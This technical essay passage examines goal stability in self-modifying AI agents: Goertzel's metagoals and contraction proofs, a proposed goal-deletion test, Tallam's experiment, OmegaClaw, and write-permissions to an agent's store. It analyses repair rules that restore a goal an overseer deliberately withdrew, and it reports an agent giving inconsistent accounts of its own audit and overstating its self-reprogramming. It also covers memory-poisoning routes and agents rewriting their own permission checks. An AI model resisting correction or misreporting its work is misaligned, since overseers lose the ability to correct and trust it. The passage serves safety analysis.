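On this view, a person's honesty is spread across habits, relationships and memories of the harm done by lying, so it could survive the loss of any one of these. It isn't just a sentence stored in the brain. Goertzel thinks most current AI systems only store their goals, because a developer could replace a prompt or a reward with its opposite without changing the rest of the system.

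The account of stability builds on Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. A metagoal is a goal about how the system manages its other goals. One kind tries to keep the top-level goals fixed, and another lets them change at a modest pace. Part of the mathematics comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be one round of self-modification and d the distance between two versions of the system. If there is a number c below 1 such that

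d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for every pair of versions x and y, then repeated rounds bring the system ever closer to a single version that F leaves unchanged. With c = 0.8, a system at a distance of 10 from that version is at most 8 away after one round and 6.4 after two. The theorem guarantees that the system settles, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would like where it settles. Goertzel describes his own proofs as rough sketches.

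He proposed metagoals because he doubted that fixed safeguards would work for systems as capable as people. Such a system's adaptable parts could find ways around its fixed parts, or the system could persuade or bribe someone to change the fixed parts. These worries are reasonable, but the paper presents them as strong opinions and doesn't test them.

The 2026 post applies the same idea to damage. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose each round of repair leaves a fraction c of the distance from the goal, and each new change or injury then adds at most an amount s. The distance after a round is then at most

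c × (previous distance) + s

and over many rounds it cannot settle above s / (1 − c). If c = 0.8 and s = 1, the limit is 5, however many changes the system goes through. If repair stops, c is 1, and the distance can grow by 1 every round without limit, even though each step looks harmless. The system can also buy larger changes with more repair. With two rounds of repair between changes, c becomes 0.64, and changes of 1.8 lead to the same limit of 5.

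Goertzel concludes that an agent needs both a checkpoint for deliberate changes and a network of memories and links from which it can rebuild a goal. A checkpoint alone doesn't stop forgetting and corruption from gradually eroding the goal, and an agent with only the network may not be able to recover from a single large approved change. In his design, each important value has its own region in the agent's store, with repair rules that derive the value again from surviving memories or reconnect it to decisions. A programmer can check whether these rules always restore the same value, whatever order they run in, because if they don't, the system never held one definite value.

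### The deletion test

The proposed test uses a copy of the agent in a sandbox. The experimenter deletes the goal's explicit statement, erases some supporting memories or cuts the links between the goal and action, then measures whether the goal returns and how long it takes. Repeating this with different amounts of damage gives what Goertzel calls the goal's regenerative depth, which is how much damage it can recover from. The experimenter can validate this measure by testing whether it predicts recovery from kinds of damage that weren't used to calculate it.

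The post reported no measurements and said experiments would follow soon. A later post about the same family of agents, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, proposes an elaborate set of environments for testing them but gives no results from deleting goals, and none appear to have been published elsewhere by early October 2026.

The closest available measurement predates the proposal and used a different kind of agent. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a language-model agent a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam then replaced this with a description that favoured quick decisions, let the agent build up memories from users who wanted speed, and finally restored the original description. Another model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems from 1 to 7:

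| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with its current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| New description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description left 68% of the shift towards a decisive style in place, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0). By the same calculation, 94% of the loss of thoroughness remained. Tallam calls the result preliminary because the experiment used one family of models and a small set of tasks.

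The experiment supports the warning that removing the visible statement may not remove the behaviour. The agent never rebuilt the deleted description, so the experiment doesn't show regrowth. A simpler explanation is that the memories still contained the users' requests. One user asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness, and an agent that followed that request was doing what a user wanted. The deletion test would need to distinguish a goal the agent reconstructs from one that survived elsewhere in its memory.

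### When regrowth is a danger

If a goal is good, regrowth helps protect it. Suppose a disk error deletes the delivery robot's goal of never leaving medicine in an unlocked room. A system that can rebuild the goal from past deliveries and complaints is safer than one that carries on without it. An intruder would also find it harder to corrupt the first system by changing one line.

The same mechanism would undo the dispatcher's change. She withdraws the goal of taking the mail to room 12 because the clerk whose round the robot copied was only covering for a colleague. That night, a repair rule finds a month of successful deliveries with no goal to explain them and restores the goal. In the post's terms, the goal has great regenerative depth, which here means that the dispatcher would have to delete a lot to remove it permanently.

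A reader commenting on Goertzel's post objected that the system could treat a justified correction to its goal as damage and undo it, because the measure of distance registers any movement away from the current goal, whatever the cause. Goertzel allows goals to change and wants deliberate changes to pass through the checkpoint. But as the post describes it, the checkpoint compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair. It doesn't test whether the new goal is better or whether the person requesting it has the authority to change the goal.

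One remedy would be to record each authorised withdrawal and make every repair rule check that record, much like the exception for parcel 7. The rule would then restore a goal that had disappeared by accident but not one that had been withdrawn. Someone would still have to make sure that the record was genuine and that no repair rule could remove it. An experimenter could extend the deletion test to cover this by deleting the same goal once as simulated damage and once as an authorised withdrawal. A system that restores the goal in both cases is robust but hard to correct.

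### OmegaClaw

Goertzel believes that agents built on OmegaClaw can have goals in this sense. OmegaClaw runs on Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a largely new version of an older framework for general AI. According to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, OmegaClaw has a working memory, a long-term memory and a symbolic store called the AtomSpace. A language model directs the work and can pass questions to two logic engines, one using Non-Axiomatic Logic, for inference under uncertainty, and the other using Probabilistic Logic Networks. The agent can also run commands on its computer and read and write files, which lets it change its own memory and code.

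The guide describes the control loop as about 200 lines that people can fully inspect and modify. But the language model's output determines what the agent does on each pass, so readers can't predict the agent's behaviour from the loop alone.

The default settings could also make it difficult to withdraw a goal from such an agent. The agent wakes up every ten minutes when idle, and the model's prompt includes up to 30,000 characters of recent history and up to 20 items from memory, so a goal deleted from the AtomSpace could return from either. Stopping the program doesn't remove the goal, because the memory remains after a restart, and the full reset in the guide erases everything else as well. The guide lists no command for removing one goal and whatever the agent derived from it.

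OmegaClaw can also examine its own beliefs. In an example from Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Patrick Hammer, the system's first developer, asked an agent called Max Botnick to audit its beliefs about itself. The agent listed seven, and a colleague named Kevin then challenged them. In one message, the agent reported that five of the seven had been inflated and that only the outside challenge had exposed this. In a later message, it reported that it had caught none of the seven itself and that Kevin had caught two.

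These figures are hard to reconcile. Perhaps five beliefs were inflated and Kevin caught two, but then it is unclear how the other three were found. Goertzel repeats both accounts without commenting on the difference. Both come from the agent, and the post includes neither the beliefs nor the criteria for calling them inflated. The accounts match only in that the agent's own audit missed the errors.

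The difference matters for the remedy that Goertzel and the agent worked out. The agent had objected that a theorem about honesty in one of Goertzel's papers assumed that an agent can detect its own errors. In the revised theorem, θ is the share of hidden errors that regular outside or scheduled audits expose, λ is the penalty for dishonesty and B reflects the cost of honest repair. The theorem requires λθ to exceed B, so no penalty is large enough if θ is zero. The agent calculated θ as 2/7, or 0.286, which requires a penalty of more than 3.5 times B. If Kevin caught two of five inflated beliefs, θ is 0.4 and the penalty must exceed 2.5 times B. If he caught all five, θ is 1 and the penalty only has to exceed B.

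The resulting proposal is sensible. Audits should compare beliefs from different parts of the agent's memory on a fixed schedule, because an agent that cannot see a contradiction will not start an audit to look for it. According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself to do this. When Goertzel asked a few days later, however, the agent replied that it had built the audit code but wasn't running it in its continuous loop. So there is no evidence yet that the new audits catch more errors than the old one.

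### Who may write to the store

An agent that acts on the contents of its store can be trusted only as far as the people and programs that can write to that store. The OmegaClaw guide warns that if users connect the agent to a public chat service, anyone who joins an unattended channel will have full access to the agent and to whatever it is permitted to do on the user's computer. It advises users to choose a unique channel name, watch the channel and stop the agent when they aren't using it. A hard-to-guess name is weak protection, because anyone who learns it gets the same access.

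AgentSpeak's acceptance test for messages is a better starting point, since it can tell senders apart. For the delivery robot, the permissions might look like this:

| Writer | May add directly | May only propose |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Delivery goals, and withdrawals of those goals | Changes to plans |
| Caretaker | Beliefs about doors, corridors and the lift | Delivery goals |
| Language model | Nothing | Beliefs, goals and rules |
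| The robot's own learning | Beliefs about how long routes take | Rules and plans |
| Programmer | Rules and plans, after testing | Changes to the permissions |

Such a table can mislead if it treats beliefs as harmless. The plan suggested earlier for inferred goals adopts a goal as soon as the belief `confirmed(P, G)` appears, so anyone who can write that belief can give the robot any goal. Anyone who can write `withdrawn(...)` can stop a delivery. A programmer therefore has to trace each kind of belief through the rules and restrict who can write it according to the most serious thing it can cause. The same applies to documents. If the robot extracts facts from the staff newsletter, anyone who can add a sentence to it can influence the robot's beliefs, by mistake or on purpose.

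The engine also needs to store the sender's name with each goal so that it can check whether the person cancelling an order is the one who gave it. The published AgentSpeak rule leaves this name out. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot in an emergency, but they need not be allowed to give it a new goal.

Permission to act also differs from what Tallam calls "authorization to become", meaning permission to change the memories, rules or code that will shape later actions. The dispatcher may let the robot open doors by itself but still want to approve any new rule about which doors to open. Tallam adds that reviewing edits one at a time is not enough, because a series of reasonable changes can add up to behaviour that nobody approved. Someone should also compare the agent's behaviour with an earlier baseline from time to time.

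These restrictions work only if the agent cannot rewrite the program that enforces them. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes a test environment in which a fixed policy program decides what the agent may do. Learned components can speed up the program's reviews but cannot make it grant new permissions. This is close to the kind of safeguard he doubted in 2024, when he was writing about much more capable systems. It also resembles the protected part of Eurisko. If an agent can run commands and edit files, the protected program has to be in a separate account or on a separate machine. Otherwise, the agent could use its permission to write files to change all its other permissions.
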